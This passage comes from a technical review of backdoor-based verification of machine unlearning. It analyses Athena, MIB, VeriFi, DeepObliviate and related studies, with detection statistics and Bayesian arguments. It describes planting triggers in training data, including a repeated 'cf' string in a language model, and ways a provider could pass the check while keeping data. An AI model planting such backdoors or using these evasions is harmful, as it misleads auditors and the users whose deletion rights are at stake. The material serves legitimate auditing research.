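| 1 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.04% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.004% | 1.3% | none seen |
| 3 | < 0.001% | < 0.001% | < 0.001% | < 0.001% | 0.04% | none seen |

The result for two CIFAR-10 users is about what we would expect if the test failed only when both had a bad trigger, which would give a failure rate of 0.14% (3.8% of 3.8%).

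Pooling gives users a single shared verdict, which makes sense only if the provider treated all their requests alike. If it deleted one user's data and kept another's, the average would fall between the results expected for deletion and non-deletion. Sommer and colleagues proposed pooling chiefly to prevent false accusations, but the table covers only failures to detect non-deletion. They give no matching figures for false accusations, or for individual users when the provider applies a backdoor defence.

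### When the provider removes only some backdoored samples

SPECTRE usually found and discarded 40% to 60% of the backdoored samples. To see how much removal the test could tolerate, Sommer and colleagues removed a random share of all the backdoored samples from the CIFAR-10 training set and trained on the rest. The third column below is an estimate based on 48 backdoored samples per user, and $\beta$ again assumes 30 queries.

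| Backdoored samples removed | $p$ | Left per user (approx.) | $q$ | $\beta$ at $\alpha = 0.001$ | $\beta$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.67% | 48 | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻³² |
| 10% | 95.20% | 43 | 11.47% | 7.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 30% | 92.97% | 34 | 8.73% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 50% | 80.55% | 24 | 7.81% | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 70% | 25.15% | 14 | 9.41% | 0.798 | 0.197 |
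| 90% | 10.12% | 5 | 9.83% | 0.999 | 0.923 |

The trigger still works 80% of the time after half the samples are removed, but only 25% of the time after 70% are removed. At 70% removal, the user expects seven or eight successes in 30 queries but needs ten to accuse the provider, so the test misses about 80% of such cases. The paper's figures support high confidence in the test only for removal of up to 50%, although its text puts the limit at 70%.

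At 70%, increasing the number of queries to 200 would reduce the miss rate to well under 1% if $p$ and $q$ were known exactly and were the same for every user. At 90%, the gap between $p$ and $q$ is only 0.29 percentage points, and detecting it nine times out of ten would take about 200,000 queries. Even then, the user would need to know $q$ almost perfectly, but $q$ varied between 7.75% and 11.47% across the rows of the table.

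Sommer and colleagues ran this experiment to simulate a defence, but its results also limit what a user can conclude about deletion. A trigger can fail even if the provider kept five of the user's 48 backdoored samples and trained on them. The users' genuine samples also stayed in the training set, and in the last row the trigger had no effect even though the model had trained on all of them.

### Detecting unauthorised training

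Before asking for deletion, a person may want to know whether a company used their data at all. *Membership Inference via Backdooring* (MIB; Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2022) used planted triggers to check this, but did not test deletion. The data owner plants a trigger in samples before publishing them, and later tests for it in a model that may have trained on them.

MIB does not require the owner to estimate $q$. It compares the measured success rate $\hat r$ with chance, $1/K$ for $K$ classes, and concludes that the model trained on the data if

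$$\sqrt{n-1}\left(\hat r - \frac{1}{K}\right) > t\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard statistical table, the t-distribution. With 30 queries, ten classes and a 5% limit on false accusations, the success rate has to exceed 23.3%. Seven successes fall just short, so the owner needs eight. This is a cautious rule, since a model that returned the target label exactly 10% of the time would reach eight only about 0.8% of the time.

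Hu and colleagues planted far fewer samples in total than Sommer and colleagues did, because only one owner took part in each main experiment:

| Dataset | Samples planted | Share of training set | Success rate with the owner's data | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| Location-30 (records of places visited) | 8 | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.9% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 157 | 0.1% | 87.2% | 0.1% |

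On CIFAR-10, the owner planted about as many samples as one user in Athena, but the trigger worked less than half as often. Much of the difference is probably due to the trigger itself. Hu and colleagues used a faint white square of three by three pixels, blended into the picture to make it hard to notice. Five randomly generated patterns had success rates of 88% to 95%, while a white square of two by two pixels did not work at all.

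Success rates also depended on the target label, ranging from 26.6% to 56.6% across five labels on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues count all five labels as successful because each rate exceeds 23.3%. But if the weakest label's true rate is 26.6%, an owner who makes only 30 queries has a 43% chance of seven successes or fewer under the binomial formula, and so would often fail to detect that the company had used their data.

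MIB also relies on the company accepting the false labels. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) removes this reliance by adding an optimised trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class, so no label has to change. It keeps MIB's t-test.

### Hiding the trigger from the provider

A provider that could recognise the backdoored samples might fake a successful deletion by deleting only those and keeping the rest. In *Verifying in the Dark*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use invisible triggers meant to prevent the provider from recognising them.

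To make honest deletion faster, they also combine the triggers with incremental learning, in which a model learns from data in stages, and an index structure that speeds up retraining after a deletion. They report that the scheme was efficient and effective in experiments on real-world datasets. Even if people can't see the trigger in the pictures, a defence like SPECTRE might still detect it, because SPECTRE examines how the model represents a sample internally.

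### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each participant downloads the current model, trains it on their own device and sends the parameter changes to a server, which averages them. In *VeriFi*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) studied how a departing participant can check that the server has removed their influence from the model. They combined seven unlearning methods with five kinds of marker, including Athena's trigger.

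The main change in VeriFi is that a participant plants the trigger only after announcing that they will leave. They train their local copy of the model on backdoored samples, upload the result and ask the server to unlearn their data, then watch how the shared model responds over the next rounds. They do not have to plan for deletion from the start, but the trigger is evidence only about the last updates they sent. A dishonest server could restore a version of the model saved just before the trigger arrived, which would erase the trigger but keep everything the model had learned from the participant in earlier rounds. Gao and colleagues assume a trusted server in their main experiments.

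Unlike Athena, VeriFi includes actual retraining. On CIFAR-10, with 100 participants, ten of whom contributed in each round, the trigger success rate was 84.8% before the server retrained from scratch and 0% afterwards. When the server used rules designed to resist malicious updates instead of plain averaging, the trigger rarely worked even before retraining. Its success rate was 6.2% under a rule called Krum and 9.8% when the server took the median of the updates. The trigger was also ineffective on all four high-resolution datasets, which contained skin images, chest X-rays, faces and everyday objects.

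Further training by the other participants can also weaken a trigger without any unlearning. In runs where the participant left and the server did nothing, the trigger's success rate at the end of training was 30.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.2% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

Gao and colleagues ranked triggers last of the five markers, partly because a backdoor affects the model that every participant uses. They preferred to mark samples on which the model already performed poorly, such as those it misclassified. When the server retrained, the model's performance on the markers rose and fell with its performance on the leaver's own data for every marker except triggers. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) calls VeriFi a pioneer of verification but criticises it for not addressing efficiency or privacy guarantees.

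*HermesHFL* (2026) repeats the comparison for a language model that several workers fine-tune together on Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank. All 200 of one worker's samples carried the trigger, the string "cf" repeated 16 times at the end of the text. Before the deletion request, the trigger worked 97.3% of the time. When the system retrained without that worker, the rate dropped to 0% in the same round and never rose above 0.3% again. When the system ignored the request, the rate stayed between 90.9% and 100%. Unlike Athena's, this experiment tracks the same trigger with and without deletion, but it covers only one worker, who had no genuine samples.

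### Use outside the laboratory

None of these studies tested a deployed service. The researchers trained the models themselves, mostly on public datasets that they divided among simulated users. Sommer and colleagues did propose that the US Federal Trade Commission recruit people to check Clearview AI.

In the experiments, users submit labelled samples, but people do not send labelled samples to Clearview, so that proposal needs another way to label the photographs. Sommer and colleagues suggest that the recruits use several social media accounts, presumably so that a photograph with the trigger appears under the wrong person's name. They say the approach needs only about 30 images. This matches the number of test queries in their experiments, but a lone EMNIST user who planted 50 samples still had a 3% chance of missing a non-deletion. Digits are also much simpler than faces, and they did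 not test face recognition. In Gao and colleagues' federated setting, the model did not learn triggers planted in photographs of faces.

Ordinary users also have to plant the trigger before training, which *EVE* (2026) describes as impractical because people cannot anticipate which samples they will later want removed. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *TruVRF*, add that the method cannot be applied to data already released. A regulator's recruits could plan ahead, but their results would show how the provider handles other people's requests only if the provider could not tell the recruits apart from everyone else.

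Like Gao and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues object that planting backdoors creates a security risk. Sommer and colleagues reply that each trigger is known only to the user who planted it, and that malicious users can plant backdoors whether or not anyone uses them to check deletion. They suggest that a cooperative provider could reserve a target label that it never uses for real predictions. Such a provider could also plant triggers itself to look for bugs in its deletion process.

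## Why the result extends to genuine samples only when all the data are removed together

Let $G$ be the user's genuine samples and $B$ their backdoored ones. A request to delete everything covers $D_f = G \cup B$. The user mainly wants to know whether $G$ was deleted, but the count of target labels depends on how much of $B$ remains in the model and hardly at all on $G$.

Call the trigger silent if the count is at or below the test's cut-off. After a request, the model can be in any of four states:

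| | $B$ no longer affects the model | $B$ still affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ no longer affects the model | Trigger silent | Trigger works |
| $G$ still affects the model | Trigger silent | Trigger works |

The test shows whether the backdoored samples were removed, but not whether the genuine ones were. The user can infer the second from the first only if the provider must either retrain without any of the user's data or ignore the request. A provider can also remove backdoored samples and keep the genuine ones. When Sommer and colleagues removed 90% of the backdoored samples and no genuine ones, the trigger stopped working.

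To infer from the removal of the backdoored samples $B$ that the genuine samples $G$ were also removed, the user has to assume that the provider either retrained without both or did nothing. *SMS* points out that this assumption is reasonable for exact unlearning, where the provider removes all the requested samples from the training set together and then trains only on what remains. Approximate unlearning doesn't guarantee that the samples are removed together, so a trigger that no longer works is evidence only about the backdoored samples. *SMS* therefore lists Athena, MIB, VeriFi and *Verifying in the Dark* as suitable for exact unlearning only. *TAPE* (2025), which proposes another way to audit unlearning, makes the same argument.

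The assumption combines three conditions:

- The request covers all of $B$ and every genuine sample the user wants to check.
- The method removes the requested samples as a unit.
- The provider either carries out the whole request or leaves the model alone.

### When the request leaves out some of the samples

Suppose a user asks the provider to delete a few genuine photographs but not the backdoored ones. An honest provider retrains without those few photographs and keeps $B$, as it is entitled to do. The trigger still works, so the user wrongly concludes that the provider ignored the request.

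In one such experiment, *SMS* planted triggers with the MIB method in 0.6% of the training set, requested the deletion of several genuine samples, and carried out the request by full retraining and by SISA with five shards. The table shows how often the check still detected the trigger.

| Dataset | Before the request | After full retraining | After SISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
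| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | 93.27% | 93.12% | 92.89% |

*SMS* counts these results as failures of MIB. The trigger correctly indicated that the backdoored samples were still in the training set, but this is not evidence about the deleted samples.

The limit on false accusations does not protect the provider here, because the user calculates the cut-off from $q$, but the trigger success rate is $p$ if $B$ stays in the training set. With the CIFAR-10 averages from Athena, $\alpha = 0.001$, and 30 queries, the user would accuse this honest provider almost every time.

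Leaving part of $B$ out of the deletion request causes the same problem. A user who requests deletion of all their genuine samples but only half of the backdoored ones should expect the trigger to keep working even if the provider complies, because on CIFAR-10 it still succeeded about 80% of the time with half the backdoored samples gone.

A trigger that stops working is also evidence only about the samples named in the deletion request. Suppose a user has 48 genuine and 48 backdoored photographs and asks the provider to delete all the backdoored ones and 12 of the genuine ones. If the provider retrains, the trigger stops working, and the user can conclude that the 12 photographs are gone. The other 36 are still in the training set, and if the user later wants to delete them, there is no working trigger left to test with. To check deletions one batch at a time, the user would have needed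 a separate trigger for each batch from the start, each with at least a few tens of backdoored samples. This makes the method poorly suited to someone who wants to remove a single photograph.

### When the method adjusts the model

Full retraining and SISA keep both $G$ and $B$ out of every step that produces the new model, so the user's copies have no influence on it. It may still classify the user's photographs correctly, because it has learned from similar photographs by other people.

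An adjusted model starts from parameters that depend on both $G$ and $B$, and the adjustment has to cancel both effects. As a rough approximation, suppose the two effects simply add up:

$$\theta_D \approx \theta_{D_r} + g + b$$

Here $\theta_D$ stands for the original parameters, $\theta_{D_r}$ for the retrained ones, $g$ for the shift due to the genuine samples and $b$ for the shift due to the backdoored ones. The provider subtracts its estimates $\hat g$ and $\hat b$, leaving errors of $g - \hat g$ and $b - \hat b$. The trigger's effect depends on the second error, so it can disappear when $\hat b$ is accurate even if $\hat g$ is far off.

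In least-squares regression, both errors vanish because the Newton step is exact. An adjustment can therefore remove the samples together when an exact formula guarantees it, but deep networks have no such formula.

Applying the method to all of $D_f$ at once also does not ensure that the model forgets the genuine and backdoored samples to a similar degree. A provider might run gradient ascent on 50 genuine and 50 backdoored samples and stop when the model gives the submitted labels to only 45 of the 100. That total could mean that the model forgot both halves to a similar degree, or that it no longer gives the target label to any backdoored sample but still classifies 45 of the 50 genuine ones as before. Experiments with approximate methods do find large differences between the two halves.

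*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a more general reason why some of these methods cannot promise the result of retraining. It considers models trained in stages and three properties that a provider might want from an unlearning method:

- *Locality*: the method uses only gradients computed on the samples to be deleted.
- *Path-independence*: the method works without knowing the order in which the model learned its data.
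- *Retrain equivalence*: the result matches a model retrained without those samples.

When a model is trained in stages, an unlearning method cannot be local (using only the deleted data $D_f$), work without a record of the model's training history, and guarantee retrain equivalence all at once. Plain gradient ascent on $D_f$ is local, and providers normally run it without such a record, so it cannot guarantee retrain equivalence. A provider could use the remaining data as well, but the amount needed typically grows with the complexity of the data. Many services train in stages because they add new uploads to an existing model. If a user's genuine and backdoored samples arrived at different times, a local method may remove them to different degrees.

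Sommer and colleagues nevertheless suggested that providers could use planted triggers to measure how well deletion methods without strict guarantees work, including methods that update the parameters directly. If the trigger still works after the update, the method has failed on the backdoored samples, but if it no longer works, the provider still has to test the genuine samples separately.

### When the provider does something in between

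*TruVRF* describes three kinds of dishonest provider, and only one neatly fits Athena's hypothesis that the provider kept the data. A "neglecting" server ignores the request. A "lazy" server removes only part of the requested data. A "deceiving" server removes the right number of samples from the right class, but not the ones requested.

A user's trigger exposes the neglecting server, and also the deceiving server if the backdoored samples stay in the training set. With a lazy server, the outcome depends on which samples it removes and how many. If it removes 90% of the requested samples at random and retrains on the rest of the data, the trigger will probably stop working, as in Athena's partial-removal experiment, even though a tenth of the genuine samples are still in the training set.

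Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat compliance as a sliding scale. They model an AI operator that chooses the parameter ε of certified unlearning, from zero for complete removal to infinity for ignoring the request, and an auditor that decides how intensively to inspect. Stricter unlearning makes the model less accurate. In their model, the operator's loss in accuracy is proportional to

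$$\frac{\eta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of the training data that it has to delete. If $\eta$ doubles, the loss at the same ε quadruples, so the operator has a reason to choose a larger ε and unlearn less thoroughly. The formula comes from a theoretical upper bound for a restricted class of models, and real operators may not weigh costs this way. But it shows why a provider under pressure from many requests might settle between full compliance and none.

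Some companies also ignore deletion requests completely. Lin and colleagues cite Everalbum and Clearview AI as companies that kept personal data after explicit deletion requests. In their review of earlier work, Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that a deceptive provider can pass a backdoor check without deleting the user's data.

### How a third possibility changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much the conclusion depends on ruling out the cases in between. The following example uses Athena's CIFAR-10 averages, 30 queries, a cut-off of eight and invented prior probabilities.

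Suppose the user considers only two possibilities, that the provider retrained without $G$ and $B$ or that it left the model untouched, and thinks them equally likely. The probability of a silent trigger is 0.9997 after retraining and about $4 \times 10^{-24}$ if the model is untouched. When the user finds the trigger silent, the probability of retraining becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9997}{0.5 \times 0.9997 + 0.5 \times 4 \times 10^{-24}} \approx 1 - 4 \times 10^{-24}$$

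Sommer and colleagues estimated a 3.8% miss rate for individual CIFAR-10 users, which lowers the figure to 96%. In both cases, the lack of a backdoor response to the trigger is strong evidence of retraining.

Now add the possibility that the provider's method removed the response to the trigger and left the influence of the genuine samples in place. This need not involve any dishonesty, since an approximate method could do it by accident. The trigger is then as likely to be silent as after retraining:

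| What happened to the model | Prior probability | Probability of a silent trigger | Probability after a silent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without $G$ and $B$ | 0.4 | 0.9997 | 0.50 |
| Left untouched | 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Only the trigger removed | 0.4 | 0.9997 | 0.50 |

After the same observation, the probability of retraining is now about one half. The observation almost rules out the untouched model but does not change the odds between the other two possibilities. More queries would not change them either, because each query is equally likely to return the target label in both cases.

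The answer therefore depends on what the user already knows about the provider's method. If the provider is a tenth as likely to remove the trigger alone as to retrain, a trigger that no longer works implies a 91% probability of retraining. If removing the trigger alone is three times as likely as retraining, that probability falls to 25%. A user who knows from other evidence that the provider always retrains can ignore the possibility that only the trigger was removed, and Athena's calculation applies again.

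A working trigger is more informative. With the priors in the table, more than eight successes would raise the probability that the model is untouched from 20% to 99.9%. The user still could not accuse the provider of ignoring the request, because an honest provider may have applied an approximate method that failed, which would produce the same result. The user can safely conclude only that the backdoored samples still influence the model, provided that the trigger does not collide with someone else's.

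The table assumes that every adjusted model keeps all the influence of the genuine samples, but some adjustments will remove that influence as well as disable the trigger. If a share $s$ of the methods that disable the trigger also remove the genuine samples' influence, the probability that this influence is gone is $0.5 + 0.5s$. Estimating $s$ requires experiments that measure the influence of both backdoored and genuine samples.

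### Certified unlearning as a middle case

Certified unlearning limits how far the adjusted model can differ from a retrained one, and the limit applies to the whole request. Sarmasarkar and colleagues explain that this guarantee must hold for any subset of the training data that users ask to delete, and that it bounds the success of every test run on the unlearned model. The guarantee therefore covers both $B$ and $G$.

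The same guarantee limits the trigger. Let $r(\theta)$ be the trigger success rate of a model with parameters $\theta$. Its average over many runs of the procedure is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(\theta)] = \int_0^1 \Pr[r(\theta) > t]\,dt$$

For every value of $t$, the probability inside the integral is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as large for unlearned models as for retrained ones. The average is therefore also at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as large. Since the average for retrained models is $q$,

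$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{unlearned}}] \le e^{\varepsilon} q$$

For $q = 7.75\%$ and ε = 0.5, this gives about 12.8%. A positive δ adds at most δ to the limit.

An average rate above 12.8% would refute a claim of ε = 0.5, but a lower rate cannot confirm it, because the certificate covers every possible test and the trigger is only one of them. A method that removed the trigger perfectly but did nothing about $G$ would have an average rate of exactly $q$ and so look as good as retraining by this measure, although a test aimed at the genuine samples might identify the unlearned model every time.

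Large values of ε allow the trigger to keep working. The definition also applies to failures of the trigger, which must be at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times as common in unlearned models as in retrained ones. With $q = 7.75\%$ and ε above about 3.1, both limits allow an average success rate of 95.67%, so the certificate is consistent with the rate Athena measured when the provider had kept the data.

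The strength of a guarantee also depends on how many samples its ε covers. If ε covers the removal of only one sample, then in the worst case it grows in proportion to the number of samples removed. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 per sample could become 9.6 for a request covering 48 genuine and 48 backdoored photographs, which is far too large for the trigger to reveal a violation.

Another difficulty is that a user sees only one deployed model, which is a single draw from the distribution the certificate describes. The 12.8% limit applies to the average over draws. If the trigger always worked in one unlearned model out of eight and never in the others, the average would be 12.5%, within the limit, but one user in eight would see the trigger work every time. This could be consistent with ε = 0.5 if the trigger also worked in about one retrained model in 13, for instance because of collisions.

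To use a single model as evidence against a certificate, the user has to know how often retrained models fail the same test. If 0.1% of retrained models fail, counting the variation from one model to the next, then under a certificate with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, at most about 0.16% of unlearned models can fail, so a failure would be strong evidence against the certificate. But a user cannot learn the failure rate for retrained models from one deployed model. Audits that estimate ε repeat the training and unlearning many times, which a user cannot do.

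For the same reason, a user cannot check exact unlearning against its definition. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable", since nobody outside the provider has that model to compare with. Lin and colleagues similarly treat ε as something an auditor can assess only through probabilistic tests.

### Deletion as a property of the procedure

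Inspecting every parameter would also fail to show whether the data were deleted, because different data can produce the same parameters. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) conclude in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, not of the final parameters.

In the simplest case, two users upload the same photograph and one asks for deletion. The provider could say that the existing model might have come from the other copy alone. Thudi and colleagues show that this argument does not require an exact duplicate. Each training step updates the parameters using the average gradient of a batch of samples. Different batches can have nearly the same average gradient, so a batch without the deleted sample may produce nearly the same update as the batch that contained it. If such a batch exists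 for every step that used the sample, the final model is consistent with a training history in which the sample never appeared.

They tested this on single training steps of a small network for handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found replacement batches that reproduced the original step with an error of around $10^{-6}$. When they restricted the search to 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error was still below $10^{-4}$. The error was much smaller with larger batches, as their theory predicts, because averages over more samples vary less.

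This is a serious problem for any definition that requires only that a model's parameters could have come from training without the data. Under such a definition, a provider might leave its model unchanged and claim to have complied. The same argument weakens training logs as proof of retraining, because a log can be plausible but false.

Thudi and colleagues go further and say that their result invalidates all existing approximate methods. This claim seems too strong for definitions that compare probabilities. A model that has memorised someone's photograph might in principle result from training on a carefully chosen sequence of other people's photographs, but ordinary retraining with random batches would almost never choose that sequence. The definitions of exact and certified unlearning compare what two procedures tend to produce, so they can distinguish such a model from one produced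 by ordinary retraining. Thudi and colleagues reply that a provider could also change how it samples its batches until the distributions match. But this changes the training procedure, and they conclude that a workable definition has to constrain that procedure. Their experiments are also limited, as they call the results initial and say that a stricter check of the training log might detect the substitution.

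In both positions, the guarantee depends on the procedure the provider followed. Thudi and colleagues say that certified methods therefore need a separate check that the provider ran the certified algorithm. Dataset-level deletion likewise depends on how the provider produced the new model, which a test of the model's answers cannot establish. Before users can treat a trigger that no longer works as evidence about their genuine samples, they need some other reason to believe that the provider retrains when it receives a deletion request.

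## What experiments show when the model is adjusted instead of retrained

Sommer and colleagues hoped that planted triggers would also help to assess deletion methods without strict guarantees, but they did not try this. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, noted that the Athena experiments included no current unlearning algorithm. In some experiments that other researchers have since run, the trigger stops working but the model still classifies most of the deleted genuine samples correctly, while in others the trigger survives a serious attempt to remove it.

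### An approximate method that passed the trigger test

He, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPOBLIVIATE*, used triggers to check an unlearning method of their own. The provider divides the training data into $N$ blocks, trains the model on one block after another and saves the parameters $M_i$ after each block $i$. To delete samples from block $d$, it reloads $M_{d-1}$, trains on block $d$ without those samples and continues with the later blocks. The deletion makes less and less difference to each further update. Once the difference is small enough, at block $d+t$, the provider stops retraining and adds the changes that the original training made from that point on:

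$$M' = \tilde{M}_{d+t} + (M_N - M_{d+t})$$

Here $\tilde{M}_{d+t}$ stands for the retrained parameters. The term in brackets comes from a training run that included the deleted samples, so the result only approximates full retraining. Deleting one CIFAR-10 image took between 1/14 and 1/33 of the computation needed for full retraining, depending on how early the provider stopped.

To check deletion, He et al. planted 500 backdoored images (1,000 for ImageNet) in one block and then deleted them all. The table shows the trigger success rate under the stricter of the two stopping rules they tested, averaged over three positions of that block.

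| Dataset | Before deletion | After full retraining | After DeepObliviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.7% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 82.9% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% |

He and colleagues took this as proof that their method had deleted the data, which is nearly right for the backdoored samples. But every sample they deleted carried the trigger, so the experiment could not show what would have happened to genuine samples in the same request.

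The method also left the trigger working slightly more often than full retraining did in all 24 comparisons, regardless of the stopping rule or the position of the backdoored block. On CIFAR-10 the gap in the table is 2.4 percentage points. A user would need about 1,200 queries to detect this gap 80% of the time at a false accusation rate of 5%, even if they knew exactly how often the trigger works on a retrained model. With 30 queries and the cut-off of eight from the Athena example, the user would almost always accept the adjusted model as a retrained one.

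### Why the trigger can fade first

An experiment in *TAPE* did include genuine samples. The researchers applied an approximate method to a model trained on MNIST and tracked its accuracy on the backdoored samples, the genuine samples in the deletion request and ordinary test images. For the backdoored samples, accuracy means the share that the model still assigned the target label. When that share reached 0%, accuracy on both the deleted genuine samples and the test images was still around 80%.

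*TAPE* does not name the unlearning method behind these curves. *SMS* reports the same order of decline on MNIST under variational Bayesian unlearning (VBU), which tries to divide the deleted samples' contribution out of the model's posterior. Accuracy collapsed quickly on the backdoored samples and fell more slowly on the deleted genuine samples and on test images.

Both papers attribute the difference to the backdoored and genuine samples effectively forming two separate datasets. Only the user's backdoored samples teach the model to link the trigger to the target label, but the features that let it recognise the user's photograph of a dog also appear in thousands of other people's photographs that remain in the training set. An adjustment meant to remove the influence of the user's samples can therefore break the trigger link with little effect on the model's performance on the remaining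 data. Damaging the dog features would make the model worse on that data, which most methods try to prevent.

In VBU, the resistance comes from a penalty for moving away from the old posterior. If the posterior for one parameter is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the whole curve by $\delta$ costs

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The curve narrows as more samples support a parameter's value, with $\sigma^2$ roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples. If 48 samples support the trigger link and 4,800 support the dog features, the penalty for the same shift is 100 times smaller for the trigger. This is a simplification, because a real network does not store the two in separate parameters, and neither paper measured these penalties.

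An example with two invented decay rates illustrates what the difference could mean for a user. Suppose each adjustment step removes 40% of the remaining trigger link but only 2% of the genuine samples' remaining influence. Suppose also that the trigger success rate falls in proportion to the link, from Athena's CIFAR-10 average of 95.67% towards 7.75%.

| Steps | Trigger link left | Trigger success rate | Genuine samples' influence left |
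|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 36% | 39.4% | 96% |
| 5 | 8% | 14.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 8.3% | 82% |

After five steps, a user who sends 30 queries should expect the trigger to work four or five times and would accept the deletion about 98% of the time, even though 90% of the genuine samples' influence would still be in the model. Reducing that influence to 5% would take about 150 steps, so a provider that stopped as soon as the trigger disappeared would stop far too early.

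### Why 80% accuracy does not prove that the data remain

The curves in *TAPE* and *SMS* are weaker evidence of retained data than they look, because a retrained model also classifies most deleted samples correctly after learning from similar ones. He et al. made this point in 2021, and it was their reason for using triggers instead of measuring accuracy on the deleted data.

This objection is especially strong on MNIST. Models in *SMS* had a test accuracy of about 99% after full retraining. Deleted digits are as new to a retrained model as test images are, so it should also classify about 99% of them correctly. The adjusted model in *TAPE* classified only about 80% of its deleted digits correctly. By this measure, it lost more accuracy than retraining would have removed, and it lost about as much on test images, which it was not meant to forget.

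If the model had retained information specific to the user's digits, it should have classified them more accurately than the test images. Accuracy was around 80% on both, with no clear difference. This does not show that the digits' influence was gone, since a model can keep detailed traces of a sample without classifying it any better. The curves show only that a trigger can stop working while the model's classification of the genuine samples changes much less.

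Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that the accuracy an unlearned model should have on the deleted data depends on which data was deleted. If a provider deletes a whole class, a retrained model should fail on it. If it deletes random samples, the retrained model should do about as well on them as on other unseen data. If it deletes samples that the original model already got wrong, the retrained model's accuracy on them is hard to predict. Accuracy on the deleted data therefore means little unless compared with that of a model retrained without that data.

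In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) made this comparison for many unlearning methods. In one experiment, they deleted 1,000 random images from the CIFAR-10 training set. They measured how many of these the model still classified correctly, and used membership inference to estimate how many looked like images it had never trained on. The table gives the results for four approximate methods, using the version of membership inference based on the model's confidence in the correct label.

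| Model | Deleted images classified correctly | Deleted images judged "unseen" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before deletion | 100% | 0.4% |
| Fully retrained | 90.1% | 19.0% |
| First-order update (uses gradients) | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Second-order update (also uses the Hessian) | 100% | 0.4% |
| SCRUB (trains a "student" copy of the model) | 100% | 0.5% |
| SalUn (changes selected parameters) | 98.6% | 15.0% |

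After the second-order update, the model was indistinguishable from the original on both measures. The first-order update and SCRUB changed the results only slightly more. SalUn came closest to retraining on the membership measure, but the model still classified nearly all the deleted images correctly.

Like accuracy, the membership score needs to be compared with a retrained model's score. Even after full retraining, the test correctly judged only 19% of the deleted images to be unseen. In *SMS*, a membership test on deleted genuine samples scored 63.86% on MNIST before deletion and 57.61% after exact unlearning with SISA. Someone who saw only the second number might conclude that the provider had kept the data.

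Accuracy is more informative when the deleted samples are unusual. Li and colleagues also deleted the 1,000 training images on which the original model had the highest loss. A model retrained without these images classified only 67.3% of them correctly, while the original model still classified 99.8% correctly after the second-order update and 99.2% after SCRUB. Gaps of more than 30 points are strong evidence that the deleted images still influenced the model.

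In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues put a four-by-four-pixel patch on 5,000 training images and relabelled them all as class 0. Most of the approximate methods, including the same four, did reduce the trigger success rate to a low level while keeping the model accurate on ordinary images. A user who had planted a trigger would probably have accepted the second-order update as a deletion, even though that method left random genuine images looking exactly as they had before.

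This comes closest to showing directly that a trigger can stop working while the model still retains genuine data. But Li and colleagues deleted genuine and backdoored images in separate runs, so they did not test a single user's request to delete both. They also took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, and better settings might have removed more. *TAPE* and *SMS* tracked both kinds of sample through the same adjustment, but did not compare the results with a retrained model's accuracy on the deleted samples. An experiment combining both designs would settle the question for a given method.

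Li and colleagues' trigger results also suggest that the user's test should check for too few successes. Their retrained model still gave the target label to about 10% of images with the trigger, the share that belonged to that class. If a user's queries have the same mix, a model that ignores the trigger should return no target labels in 60 queries only about 0.2% of the time. Such a result would suggest that the provider had pushed the model away from the target label instead of retraining it. Athena's test would accept the deletion, because it checks only for too many successes. If the user leaves out images of the target class, however, a rate near zero is normal.

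The second is to also query the deployed model with an unused trigger. One method, L-CODEC, damaged the model so badly that it assigned every image to class 0, which was also the target label. The trigger success rate was therefore close to 100%, but testing an unused trigger would have revealed that any other pattern, or none, gave the same result.

### Why MIB scores 0% in one paper and 100% in another

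*TAPE*, *SMS* and *EVE* each compare a new verification method with MIB, the trigger check by Hu and colleagues. MIB's scores seem to contradict one another. We need to know which samples the researchers deleted and what "verifiability" means in each paper to interpret them.

| Paper | Samples deleted in the MIB test | Unlearning method | What "verifiability" counts | MIB's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
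| *SMS* | Genuine only | Retraining, SISA | Cases where the trigger is still detected | 93–100% |
| *TAPE* | Genuine only | SISA | Deleted samples correctly recognised as deleted | 0% |
| *TAPE* | Backdoored only | SISA and three approximate methods | Deleted samples correctly recognised as deleted | High |
| *EVE* | Not stated | VBU | Target samples that the unlearned model misclassifies | 93–100% |

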